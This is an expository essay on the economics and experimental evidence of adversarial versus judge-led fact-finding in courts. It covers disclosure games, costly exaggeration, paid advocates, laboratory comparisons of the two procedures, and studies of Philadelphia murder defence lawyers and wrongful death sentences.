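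Competition between the parties helps the judge much less when their interests are not really opposed. If the driver is the cyclist's brother-in-law and the driver's insurer will pay, both men may prefer to withhold the report. Milgrom and Roberts found that in such cases the judge may need both competing parties and a sceptical attitude.

Laboratory results partly fit the theory. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) describes two experiments in which people could hide information but could not lie. Jin and colleagues found that a single party hid some information, so either the judges were not sceptical enough or the parties did not expect them to be. Sheth found that competing parties revealed significantly more, though still not everything.

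*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) extends the argument for scepticism to a party who investigates in secret and has limited ability to misreport what she finds. In equilibrium, the judge is as sceptical as possible of her claims and learns everything she discovered, but he does not learn what she chose not to look into.

### When neither side has decisive evidence

Judges often have to decide cases in which neither party has produced conclusive evidence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared a judge who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. He assumed that the investigating judge was, on average, as well informed as the parties, which removes the advantage of having two people look. The adversarial procedure still did better, because the judge could place the burden of proof on one side and so learn something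 even when the evidence was inconclusive.

Suppose the driver is equally likely to have been on his phone or not. If he wasn't, he has an 80% chance of proving it, since he can get his own phone records. If he was, the cyclist has only a 40% chance of proving it. An investigating judge would find out the truth 60% of the time in either case, the average of the two parties' chances. In the other 40% of cases, the judge has to guess and is right half the time, so he is right 80% of the time overall.

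The judge in the adversarial version can rule against the driver unless the driver proves his innocence. If the driver was on the phone, the judge is always right. If he wasn't, the judge is right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy is 90%, even though the parties know no more on average than the investigator did. An innocent driver can usually clear himself, so his failure to do so is evidence that he was on the phone. Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, drew the same lesson from Shin's model, that when a party should be able to get favourable evidence easily and doesn't present any, the judge can infer that the party is hiding something.

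The gain depends on placing the burden correctly. If the judge believed the driver unless the cyclist proved her accusation, accuracy would fall to 70%, below the investigator's. In this simplified version, the gain also disappears if both parties have the same 60% chance of finding proof. The judge therefore has to know which party had better access to the evidence. This is easy in the phone example, but a judge in a dispute between two chemical companies might well get it wrong.

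### Judges who just count

Few jurors reason about equilibrium strategies. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side has picked out the part that favours it. The jury is also biased by beliefs it held before the trial. In this idealised model, the jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

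Two parties who each show only favourable evidence can still lead a judge to the right answer. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the judge does not know this. One party wants him to think that heads are common, and the other wants him to think that tails are. Each party tosses the coin 20 times in private and shows him only the favourable results. On average, the heads party shows 14 heads and hides 6 tails, while the tails party shows 6 tails and hides 14 heads. The judge does not suspect either party of hiding results, so he counts the 14 heads and 6 tails he sees and correctly concludes that the coin lands heads 70% of the time.

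If the heads party makes 40 tosses, it will have about 28 heads to show. The judge sees 28 heads and 6 tails and infers that the chance of heads is 28/34, or about 82%. One side has searched for longer, but neither has lied or changed how it selects evidence.

| Tosses by heads party | Tosses by tails party | Heads shown | Tails shown | Estimate from counting | Estimate if the judge knows the tosses |
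|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% | 70% |
| 40 | 20 | 28 | 6 | 82% | 70% |
| 20 | 40 | 14 | 12 | 54% | 70% |
| 40 | 40 | 28 | 12 | 70% | 70% |

These are average results, and the actual counts would vary by luck. The pattern follows from a simple rule:

odds of heads as shown = true odds of heads × (tosses by heads party ÷ tosses by tails party)

If one party reports only the heads from 40 tosses and the other only the tails from 20, true odds of 7:3 become 28:6, or 14:3. A judge who knows the number of tosses can correct for this, because 28 heads from 40 tosses is 70% and 6 tails from 20 is 30%. Either party's evidence would have been enough by itself. A judge who knows only that the first party searched twice as long can still halve the odds to 14:6, which equals the true 7:3.

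So the naive judge needs two parties who search equally hard, and the sophisticated judge needs to know how hard each party searched. In practice, a party has most reason to hide its unfavourable tosses, so the judge will rarely have a reliable count. Requiring each party to announce its tosses before making them would help a great deal. Doubling both parties' resources makes the counts less subject to luck but leaves an unequal ratio unchanged.

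Posner argued that the contest is likely to favour the side that deserves to win, because the party with the stronger case can usually find favourable evidence more cheaply. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and each toss costs $10, 14 heads cost about $200, but 14 tails take some 47 tosses and cost about $467. With equal budgets, the side that is right can afford to show more favourable evidence. But a large insurer can outspend an injured cyclist by much more than two to one, and if it does, Posner's argument doesn't help her.

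A later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), compared an adversarial judge who used the most favourable piece of evidence each party could produce with an inquisitorial judge who used the average of a neutral sample. The parties knew more than the inquisitor but were not neutral. Neither procedure was always better, because the two most extreme results in a sample can be a good guide to the middle if errors stay within fixed limits, but a very poor one if an occasional result is wildly wrong.

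### Why pay advocates to search?

The coin example takes the number of tosses as given, but someone has to pay for the search for evidence, and the judge often cannot see how much work the searcher did. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) used this problem to argue for hiring two partisans instead of one neutral investigator.

Suppose a town council must decide whether to raise the speed limit on a road, lower it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for raising it and separate evidence for lowering it. Looking for either kind costs $100 of effort and succeeds half the time. If the council receives evidence on one side only, it changes the limit accordingly. If it receives evidence on both sides or on neither, it leaves the limit alone. The council can't observe effort, and it can tie pay only to the decision.

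No bonus based on the decision will get a neutral investigator to look for evidence on both sides. Suppose he is paid a bonus when the limit changes. If he looks for one kind of evidence, he has a 50% chance of the bonus. If he looks for both kinds, his chance is still 50%, because he must find exactly one. Finding both leaves the limit unchanged, just as finding neither does. The second search therefore costs him $100 and gains him nothing. Paying him when the limit stays the same is even worse, since he could then collect the bonus without searching.

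The council can get both searches done by hiring two advocates. It promises one $400 if it raises the limit and the other $400 if it lowers the limit. Each advocate wins if she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which happens 25% of the time, so her expected bonus of $100 just covers the cost of searching. The council's expected payment for both searches is $200.

If each search succeeds only 30% of the time, the council can persuade a neutral investigator to do both. The second search raises his chance of a bonus from 30% to 42%, so the bonus has to be at least $833. The council then expects to pay him about $350, while two advocates would still cost $200. This matches the general result that advocates either produce more information than a neutral investigator or cost less.

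The council could avoid the problem by paying for evidence directly, if it could tell good evidence from padding. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, allowed pay to depend on the information provided as well as on the decision, and still found that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts. Officials can also be motivated by things other than money. The legal scholar John Langbein, whose work Posner discussed, defended inquisitorial courts but conceded that partisan search protects against lazy officials. He proposed designing judges' careers to reward diligence. Posner thought this would be hard to do in America, citing widespread dissatisfaction with its administrative agencies, which work somewhat similarly.

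### An opponent can weaken the incentive to search

Dewatripont and Tirole's council sets payments to get the right amount of searching. A lobby group or a company in a lawsuit already has its own stake in the result, and nobody adjusts that stake for this purpose. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies such parties and finds that each may search less when another is also searching, even if the other wants the opposite decision.

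Showing no proof hurts a supporter's case less when he faces an opponent. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false. Its supporter finds proof half the time if it is true, and nothing he wants to show if it is false. A sceptical judge who hears only from the supporter, and sees no proof, lowers the probability of the claim from 50% to 33%. Proof would raise it to 100%, so the supporter gains 67 percentage points by showing proof rather than nothing.

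If the supporter has an opponent, who finds disproof half the time when the claim is false and never when it is true, the judge also learns from the opponent's silence. When both sides are silent, their silences cancel out and the judge stays at 50%, so the supporter's proof is now worth only 50 points. If the effort of searching is equivalent to 55 points for each piece of proof he expects to find, he will search when alone but not when he has an opponent.

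The judge has to choose between more parties and better-informed ones, and Kartik and colleagues showed that he may prefer to hear a single biased expert. This conflicts with the intuition that a party works harder when it faces an opponent. The result depends on assuming that the parties' payoffs rise in proportion to the judge's belief, so that moving him from 45% to 55% is worth as much as moving him from 85% to 95%. That assumption may fit a lobby group that wants a regulator to be a bit more lenient. In a civil trial where the plaintiff wins at anything above 50%, a little evidence near that threshold can decide the case, so the result may not hold.

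### When competition reveals less

Gentzkow and Kamenica asked whether the parties would reveal more if they competed than if they agreed on a common strategy. In their model, information costs nothing, and each party chooses what to investigate before knowing what it will find. All findings then become public.

In their example, two drug companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can reveal how well its own drug works for each patient or reveal nothing. The table shows the share of all patients who buy from each company.

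| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

A company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does. For instance, if company 2 reveals and company 1 doesn't, 80% of patients learn that company 2's drug works poorly for them, and those who always buy something choose company 1. So neither company reveals anything, and each sells to 25% of patients. If the companies colluded, both would reveal everything and each would sell to 34%, so in this case competition leaves patients worse informed.

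The result reverses if each company can test the other's drug. Each would then reveal its rival's results, and patients would learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved more generally that competition is guaranteed not to reveal less than collusion, whatever the parties want, only if each party alone can produce any additional information that all of them could produce together. They call such a setting "Blackwell-connected", after the statistician David Blackwell.

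In a lawsuit, this is an argument for letting each side examine the other's documents and witnesses. The cyclist's lawyer has good reason to reveal the driver's phone use, but he can do so only if he can get the phone records. Even with access, both lawyers may leave the traffic-light record unexamined. The theorem allows this because they would have done the same if they had colluded.

### When the parties can exaggerate

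Most of the models so far rule out faking, but a witness can overstate her pain and an expert can stretch an estimate. In *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet let each party misstate the facts at a cost that rises increasingly fast with the size of the distortion. They suggested that expert witnesses charge more the further they have to depart from the truth.

In Emons and Fluet's basic formula, a distortion of size d costs d²/2, apart from the fixed cost of testifying. Suppose one unit is $10,000 and the cyclist's true damages are $50,000. If she alone testifies, she claims $60,000, because up to that point another dollar of exaggeration costs her less than the dollar it adds to the award. The judge expects this, subtracts $10,000 and awards the correct $50,000. She has spent $5,000 on exaggeration and gained nothing, but if she honestly claimed $50,000, the judge would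 award her only $40,000. Emons and Fluet pointed out that she exaggerates just as much as she would before a judge who believed her.

If the driver testifies as well, the judge can average the two figures. Another dollar in the cyclist's claim then adds only 50 cents to the award, so she exaggerates less and claims $55,000. The driver says $45,000, and the average is again correct. Each spends $1,250 on distortion, and the total of $2,500 is half of what the cyclist spent when she testified alone. Hearing both is therefore worthwhile if the fixed cost of testifying is below $2,500, even though the judge's decision was already accurate with one party.

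A judge who always averages the two claims has the same weakness as the judge who counts coin tosses. If exaggerating costs the cyclist half as much as it costs the driver, she claims $60,000 against his $45,000, and the average is $52,500. A judge who knows about the difference in costs can subtract the extra $2,500. Emons and Fluet assume that everyone knows how easily each party can falsify evidence, which is a demanding assumption when the parties and their experts are strangers to the judge.

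The order of testimony matters too. Emons and Fluet found an equilibrium in which the parties testify in turn and both tell the truth, because if the first exaggerated, the second would exaggerate in return.

*Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models parties who choose whether to testify. In equilibrium they never both do. If the judge expects damages of $50,000 and testifying has a fixed cost of $5,000, nobody testifies when the true figure is between $45,000 and $55,000, because changing the award is not worth the expense. The judge awards $50,000 and is wrong by up to $5,000. Outside that range, the party who would gain from a correct award testifies and exaggerates, and the judge awards the correct amount. A judge who could order the parties to testify would get every case right. On accuracy alone, the model therefore favours a judge who controls the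 hearing, although here the judge controls only who testifies and does no independent investigation.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Averaging works when the judge is choosing a number, but many judges have to choose between two options, such as guilty and not guilty. *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) examines this case with two parties who both know the truth, want opposite decisions and face a larger penalty for bigger lies.

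In some equilibria of this model, the judge always decides correctly, but Vaccari argued that these rest on strange beliefs, because the judge would have to assume that a party making an unexpected report had deliberately harmed its own case. With more sensible beliefs, the judge learns only part of the truth. Each party misreports some of the time, unpredictably, so when the reports conflict, the judge knows that at least one party is misreporting but can't infer the facts from the reports. If the two parties are evenly matched, the judge sides with the more extreme report, which is sometimes the false one.

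In this setting, an exaggeration is wasted if it is too small to change the decision or if the opponent exaggerates more. If a party exaggerated by a predictable amount, its opponent would have reason to exaggerate slightly more. The judge therefore cannot subtract a fixed distortion, as was possible with the claim for damages.

Vaccari contrasted this with two simpler cases. The judge learns nothing from the parties if lying carries no penalty and their interests conflict, and everything if lying is impossible. A procedure that penalizes lying, for instance through perjury charges or the loss of a professional reputation, falls between these cases.

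Albertazzi and colleagues tested a version of this model in the laboratory. Participants played in groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, a computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero, and the decision-maker guessed whether it was positive or negative. Two senders knew the number. One earned more if the decision-maker guessed positive, and the other earned more if the guess was negative. A sender could report any number in the range, but paid a cost proportional to the report's distance from the truth. In some sessions both senders reported, and in others only one did.

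Decisions were no better with two senders than with one. Total spending on misreporting about doubled, because each sender spent roughly as much as a lone sender did, even though each misled the decision-maker much less often. In theory, the decision-makers could have been right every time under either arrangement, but they sometimes believed false reports and sometimes rejected true ones. They still did much better than the least informative equilibria predicted.

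Experiments in which participants can lie without penalty have had mixed results. Albertazzi and colleagues cite three. Adding a second expert did not improve decisions in the experiments by Battaglini and colleagues and by Minozzi and Woon, but it led the experts to reveal more in the one by Lai and colleagues. The results of Sheth's experiment, in which participants could hide information but not lie, also favoured competition. These studies are few and differ in design, but they suggest that an opponent is more useful for producing what the other side has hidden than for correcting what it has made up. A judge can read a document that one party left out, but hearing two people assert different numbers gives him no way to check either.

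### Assumptions behind the results

The favourable results assume a judge who can absorb everything the parties show. Gentzkow and Kamenica say that no party in their model can drown out the other's information with useless messages. A company that answers a request for one memo by delivering 40,000 pages has technically disclosed it, but the judge may never find it. The results also assume that the parties act at the same time. If they take turns, a party may withhold something helpful because revealing it would provoke the opponent to reveal something worse. Emons and Fluet's truthful equilibrium relies on a similar fear of retaliation, which can discourage lies as well as honest disclosure.

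The judge must also be open to persuasion. Posner described an experienced judge who starts each trial believing that the odds of guilt are 100 to 1. Evidence that favours innocence by 8 to 1 would lower the odds only to 12.5 to 1, so the judge would still convict. Once lawyers understand this, they have little reason to collect evidence. The judge keeps relying on odds learned from earlier trials, when lawyers did collect evidence, and those odds become less and less accurate. Froeb and Kobayashi's biased jury avoided this problem only because both sides chose to produce evidence.

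In most of these models, the parties also judge their own position accurately. Emons and Fluet's parties and Vaccari's senders all know the exact damages. But in the bargaining experiment described earlier, people who read the same file from opposite sides expected very different awards. A cyclist who has convinced herself that an old hospital report is irrelevant will not realise that the judge holds its absence against her, so she may not show it even when showing it would help. The driver can still produce the report if he has a copy. The problem is harder to fix if both sides are so sure of winning that they stop looking for evidence early, because a sceptical judge can draw out only the evidence that somebody has collected.

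## Trials run by the parties and trials run by the judge

Economic theory doesn't settle in general whether a judge should gather the evidence or leave that to the parties. An experiment can compare the two arrangements directly, because the experimenter writes the case and can decide in advance who ought to win. In *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*, Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022) listed the only four such studies they knew of, the oldest from 1972.

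### Two presenters and a judge who expects guilt

Fuller claimed that hearing two partisans keeps a judge from settling on an answer too early. John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested this in a 1972 experiment with college students as the judges. The students had to decide whether a man who had responded violently to an assault in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard 50 short statements of fact, half of which made his response look justified and half excessive. Before the hearing, the researchers led some students to expect that he was guilty.

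In the adversarial version, two people sat at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", and each read the 25 statements that helped their side. In the other version, one person read all 50, in the same two groups. Students with no prior expectation reached similar verdicts either way. Those who expected guilt convicted more often after hearing one presenter than two. The gap was widest partway through, when the students with a single presenter had heard only the incriminating statements. Perhaps seeing a second person waiting to speak reminded the students with two presenters that there was more to come.

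Damaska accepted these results but denied that they showed which procedure is better at finding the truth. Nobody in the experiment examined a witness. The students received the statements as established facts and only had to judge whether the violence was lawful, so the hearing was more like closing arguments than taking evidence. Continental courts also hear closing arguments from both sides. More seriously, the judge only listened in both versions. An inquisitorial judge asks the questions, so the experiment left out any advantage that the judge's questioning might bring.

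The experiment also had no right answer, so the students who resisted their expectation of guilt may have been the ones who were wrong. With 25 statements on each side, even a slight preconception could tip the decision, but it might have mattered much less in a lopsided case. An expectation of guilt makes a judge less accurate only if it is stronger than the facts warrant. If 80 of every 100 defendants are guilty, a judge who starts from that assumption will make fewer mistakes than one who assumes 50 are, although more of his mistakes will be wrongful convictions.

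Damaska proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunk driver, list everything a careful viewer could see, and show the film to people who would act as witnesses. Some judges would then question the witnesses themselves, while others would listen to two lawyers examine and cross-examine them. The researchers would compare each judge's findings with the list. Some judges would see other film clips beforehand, designed to give them a preconception about what usually happens in such cases. Going by Guerra and colleagues' descriptions, none of the four studies they list followed this plan.

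### The weaker side searches harder

The 1973 experiment by Lind and colleagues examined lawyers' work before the hearing. Law students bought facts about a stabbing, and the researchers set the share of facts that helped a student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%. The table shows the average number of facts bought by students who served a client against an opponent doing the same, and by students who served the court alongside another neutral.

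| Share of facts that helped | Partisan against partisan | Neutral with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutrals when most of what they found hurt their case. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, the differences could have been due to chance. Lind and colleagues suggested that neutral investigators stop once they feel confident about what happened, while partisans stop once they have enough to win, so partisans whose case looks bad have to keep looking.

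The weaker side's extra searching changes the mix of facts the judge sees. A student with the weak case bought 27.5 facts, about 7 of them favourable, while her opponent bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each showed only the favourable ones, 7 of the 20 facts the judge saw, or 35%, would support the weaker side, although only 25% of the facts found did. In the pairs' actual presentations, Lind and colleagues measured about 36%. This is the coin-tossing problem from the theory of unequal search, with the losing side making the extra tosses. When the facts were evenly balanced, the partisans presented a mix close to 50–50. In every case, pairs of neutral students presented roughly the mix they had found.

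Whether the shift from 25% to 36% makes the judge more or less accurate depends on why the evidence looked lopsided. If the first few witnesses happened to be hostile to one side, and a full investigation would have found evidence evenly divided, 36% is closer to the truth than 25%. Lind and colleagues considered this a possible merit of adversarial procedure. If the weaker side is weak because it is wrong, the extra searching makes a clear case look closer than it is. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers held the share of favourable facts constant however long a student searched. In a real investigation, a longer search would tend to correct an unrepresentative start, whoever carried it out.

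The results also did not support the standard claim that adversaries bring out more facts in total. Every kind of pair presented an average of 18 to 20 different facts, with no reliable differences between them. Pairing a partisan with a neutral consistently tilted the evidence towards the partisan's client. When the facts were evenly split, the judge heard a 60–40 split in the client's favour, and when they favoured the client 75–25, the judge heard 88–12. Lind and colleagues compared this arrangement to German criminal courts, where the defence lawyer serves the client but the prosecutor is less of an advocate than an American one. A society that wants to favour defendants might choose it for that reason, but the tilt is the same whether the defendant is innocent or guilty.

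In the experiment, partisans who faced another partisan passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own side than partisans who faced a neutral did. Lind and colleagues suggested that students who badly wanted to win misread some unfavourable facts as favourable and handed them over by mistake, which would be a case of motivated reasoning. Consistent with this, the students who most overestimated how much of the evidence helped them also tended to be the least selective (a correlation of −0.60). The explanation came after the result, so it needs a separate test, but it suggests that lawyers who deceive themselves can occasionally give a judge evidence that a clear-headed lawyer would have held back.

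### When one party holds the decisive fact

Block, Parker and colleagues set up disputes with a right answer in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2010, first published in 2000). They called the party who ought to win Mr. Right and the party who ought to lose Mr. Wrong. Mr. Wrong held information that would discredit his own case. A third participant, the referee, decided each dispute.

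In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled which facts came out and how, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the whole inquiry, and the parties took part only as witnesses with an interest in the result. This corrected the main fault Damaska had found in the 1972 design. According to Guerra and colleagues, the experiment compared the procedures on whether the hidden fact came out and whether the referee decided accurately.

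The researchers also varied what Mr. Right knew. The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions when only Mr. Wrong knew the damaging fact, but the adversarial procedure did better on both measures when Mr. Right received a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding.

A plausible explanation is that an opponent needs a clue to a hidden fact to know what to ask, but with that clue can question a witness better than any judge. Suppose the cyclist who sued over her back injury had also fallen off a ladder a month before the accident. If the driver's lawyer has never heard of the fall, he may not ask about it, and he may be afraid to ask open questions whose answers could hurt his client. A judge has no client to protect and can ask her about every injury she has had that year. But if the lawyer has seen a photograph of her on crutches, taken before the accident, he will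 ask where she was that week, who treated her and why, and will keep going when she is vague. A judge without the photograph might accept her first answer.

If this is right, much depends on what each party knows about the other's evidence before the hearing, and courts can change that. This knowledge also limits what others can infer from a party's silence, because neither a judge nor an opponent can hold the absence of an X-ray against the cyclist if they don't know that she fell.

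### When the decisive fact stays hidden

Even the better procedure sometimes fails to reveal the fact, and the referee must still decide. Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, used part of the same data to study these decisions. They tested the prediction from Shin's model that an adversarial judge decides more accurately when one party is better informed, because the judge can treat that party's failure to produce evidence as a reason to rule against it.

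When the decisive fact stayed hidden, inquisitorial decisions were more accurate. An earlier version, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), reports that the referees did not reason as Shin had assumed and were more like the naive judges in other models. Experienced judges might do better, or a legal rule that assigns the burden of proof might make this reasoning unnecessary.

Adversarial referees were also more likely to divide the disputed money equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory had predicted. Whether this is a fault depends on how one measures error. Suppose $100 is at stake and should all go to Mr. Right. An equal split is wrong by $50 every time. A referee who awards everything to one party, and picks the right one 60% of the time, is wrong by $100 in 40% of cases, for an average error of $40. By that measure, acting on even weak evidence is better than splitting.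 If large errors are especially harmful, we can square each error before averaging. The split then averages 2,500 and the all-or-nothing referee 4,000. He would have to pick correctly more than 75% of the time to do better than the split.

The experiment therefore supports judge-led inquiry only when the opponent has no idea what is being hidden or when the hidden fact never emerges. Its support for adversarial procedure is also conditional. All these comparisons come from a single set of laboratory disputes, so it would be rash to judge the courts of Germany or the United States by them.

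### Truth as the parties see it

Comparing procedures is harder because litigants can't reliably tell us which one found the truth. In the first of two studies in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014), people thought that adversarial procedure produced less truth but more justice than inquisitorial procedure. In the second, litigants' ratings of truth and justice depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute under adversarial procedure, but not under inquisitorial procedure.

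These ratings are a poor substitute for measured accuracy. Even a court that finds the facts correctly in every case produces losers, and if they rate it badly, the ratings partly reflect who won. Motivated reasoning is an obvious possible explanation for low ratings from losers, but a litigant who knows what happened can also reasonably treat a loss as evidence that the court makes mistakes. That doesn't easily explain why the result had no such effect on ratings of inquisitorial procedure, since an inquisitorial judge can also get things wrong. People may see an adversarial result as the work of the lawyers and an inquisitorial one as the work of a neutral official, and trust the official more than his record justifies.

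### Disputes that never reach a judge

Guerra and colleagues criticised the earlier experiments for starting with the trial. The experimenter supplied the disputes, and nobody could avoid the accident, settle the claim or overspend on lawyers. Guerra and colleagues added these stages. A potential defendant chooses whether to take care. If he harms someone, the two sides can settle. If they don't, each decides how much to spend on a trial, and the side that spends more wins.

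They represented the judge's own inquiry as a head start for the party who is in the right, whether a careful defendant or the victim of a careless one. The larger the head start, the more inquisitorial the system. Suppose damages are $100 and the head start is worth $20. A careful defendant then wins unless the plaintiff outspends him by more than $20. In equilibrium, total spending equals the damages minus the head start, and the chance that the right party wins works out as

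½ × [1 + (head start ÷ damages)²]

The table gives some results for damages of $100. The last two columns assume that the parties settle halfway between the least the plaintiff would accept and the most the defendant would pay. The correct payments are $100 from a careless defendant and nothing from a careful one.

| Head start | Total spending at trial | Right party wins | Careless defendant settles for | Careful defendant settles for |
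|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80 | 52% | $60 | $40 |
| $50 | $50 | 62.5% | $75 | $25 |
| $80 | $20 | 82% | $90 | $10 |

A careful defendant in the first row would pay $40 he does not owe to avoid an expensive trial he might lose. Errors at trial therefore also affect cases that settle before trial. In Guerra and colleagues' laboratory test, the more inquisitorial version led to less spending on trials, fewer settlements and more wins for careful defendants. Potential defendants also took more care, but this effect was not always statistically significant.

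The result on accuracy, however, follows from the assumption that the judge's inquiry always gives the head start to the party who is right. A judge who forms a mistaken theory of the case would give it to the wrong party, and making the system more inquisitorial would then make it less accurate. Guerra and colleagues noted that researchers had not seriously questioned the supposed superior expertise of continental judges, and their own design doesn't test it either. The results on spending and settlement are more informative because they show how people respond when lawyers have less influence on the outcome.

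### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

In real courts, researchers rarely know who should have won, but they can sometimes find out whether the lawyer made a difference. Simply comparing the clients of good and bad lawyers would be misleading, because rich defendants hire better lawyers and lawyers choose promising cases. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied a city where lawyers were assigned to defendants by chance.

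About 95% of murder defendants in Philadelphia could not afford a lawyer. From April 1993, a court clerk kept a log of these defendants and assigned every fifth one to the Defender Association, a nonprofit office of salaried public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the others. Anderson and Heaton studied 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The two groups were similar in age, race, neighbourhood and criminal record, as expected from a rotation that left little to anyone's judgment.

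Many defendants later changed lawyers, often because the public defenders had previously represented a witness in the case. By the formal arraignment, only 59.2% of defendants assigned to public defenders still had one, while 15.5% of those assigned to private lawyers had switched to one. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the groups as the clerk had first assigned them, then scaled up the difference to account for the switching. For example, 26.2% of defendants assigned to private lawyers received life sentences, against 19.5% of those assigned to public defenders. Assignment to a public defender raised the chance of having one by 43.7 percentage points, so the 6.7-point gap in life sentences implies an effect of about 15 points for defendants whose type of lawyer depended on the assignment.

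Anderson and Heaton used a fuller version of this method, which also adjusts for defendants' characteristics. They estimated that public defenders reduced their clients' murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. They found no difference in the total number of charges on which courts found defendants guilty.

The effects on punishment are better supported than the effect on convictions. In the unadjusted figures, 56.5% of the defendants assigned to private lawyers were convicted of murder, against 54.3% of those assigned to public defenders, a gap that could easily be chance. Simple scaling of that gap implies a reduction of about 9%, so roughly half of the reported 19% comes from the statistical adjustments. The same rough calculation gives reductions of 54% in life sentences and 23% in time in prison, close to the published estimates. Anderson had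 worked for the Defender Association for eight years, as the paper discloses, and the clerk's rotation is valuable partly because it leaves less room for a researcher's sympathies to affect the comparison.

The private lawyers had little reason to prepare. The city paid them a flat $1,333 for a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for preparing one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. In comparable federal cases, where the defendant could have faced the death penalty but prosecutors did not seek it, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours. For that many hours, $2,000 comes to less than $5 an hour. A private lawyer could take any number of cases and had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert. The public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators on staff and their own budget for experts.

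Since the groups were alike, about the same proportion of each must actually have been guilty of murder. If courts convict 57% of one group and 46% of the other, as the 19% estimate implies, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 11 percentage points, whatever the true proportion is. We can't tell from this which group's verdicts were more accurate, because the public defenders may have prevented wrongful convictions or won lesser verdicts for murderers. Part of the difference may also come from questions of legal classification, such as whether a killing counts as murder, to which accuracy in the strict sense doesn't apply.

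Still, the size of the effects weakens a common defence of adversarial trials, that two opposed advocates correct each other's selective disclosure. This correction requires both advocates to investigate and prepare their cases. In Philadelphia, paying a lawyer to take one side was not enough to produce a diligent search. Lawyers also needed investigators and a fee that rewarded preparation, and four out of five defendants had a lawyer with neither.

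### Wrongful death sentences

In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (2014), Samuel Gross and colleagues tried to estimate how often courts convict innocent people. For most crimes this is hopeless, because few people look for mistakes after the trial. But while a prisoner faces execution, lawyers and courts keep re-examining the case, so mistakes are much more likely to be found.

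Most prisoners sentenced to death in the United States, however, later have their sentences reduced to life imprisonment. The search for errors then slackens, and the chance of exoneration drops sharply. Counting exonerations therefore misses innocent people who left death row before anyone had cleared them. Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a study before it ends. From the rate of exoneration among prisoners still under threat of execution, they calculated that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death would eventually have been cleared if everyone had stayed under that threat.

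They considered this a conservative estimate, since some innocent prisoners would never find the evidence to clear themselves. The estimate assumes that courts exonerated the right people, though a few of those released may have been guilty. But an error rate of about one in 25 in the cases where the stakes are highest is hard to reconcile with the belief that a contest between lawyers reliably exposes false accusations.

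The estimate is much weaker as a comparison of procedures. It covers only wrongful convictions, not the guilty people the same courts acquitted. It also doesn't show whether a lying witness, an idle defence lawyer or a jury that ignored good evidence caused the mistakes. There is no matching figure for judge-led trials. Germany has no death penalty, so its prisoners do not get the special scrutiny that made the American calculation possible. Murders that lead to a death sentence are also unusual crimes, with great public pressure for a conviction, so nobody can safely apply the 4.1% to burglaries.

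### Guilty pleas and duties to disclose

A guilty plea ends a case without a trial. In Anderson and Heaton's data, 28.1% of defendants assigned private lawyers pleaded guilty, compared with 38.4% of those assigned public defenders. So the public defenders, who had more resources, took fewer cases to trial, yet their clients spent less time in prison. Fees may have contributed to the difference in pleas, since private lawyers earned more by going to trial. A Philadelphia judge who reviewed payments in capital cases concluded that the payment system penalized lawyers for handling cases properly.

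A plea bargain can be good for the client and still produce an inaccurate result. Suppose an innocent man has a 30% chance of being convicted at trial and serving 20 years, so his expected prison time is 6 years. If the prosecutor offers 4 years for a plea, he can reduce his expected time by confessing to something he didn't do. A guilty man facing the same evidence has the same reason to accept, so the plea does little to distinguish the guilty from the innocent. If the innocent man's lawyer finds a new witness and cuts the risk of conviction to 15%, his expected time falls to 3 years, less than the offer. The quality of lawyers therefore matters even in cases that never go to trial, but only if they investigate before advising clients to plead.

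The defendant's lawyer can judge a plea offer better if he knows what the police have found. Damaska observed that adversaries are often reluctant to share evidence, while the official who prepares an inquisitorial trial normally passes all the evidence to the court. American law imposes duties to disclose to try to make up for this reluctance. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defendant if it is material, meaning roughly that it could have affected the result.

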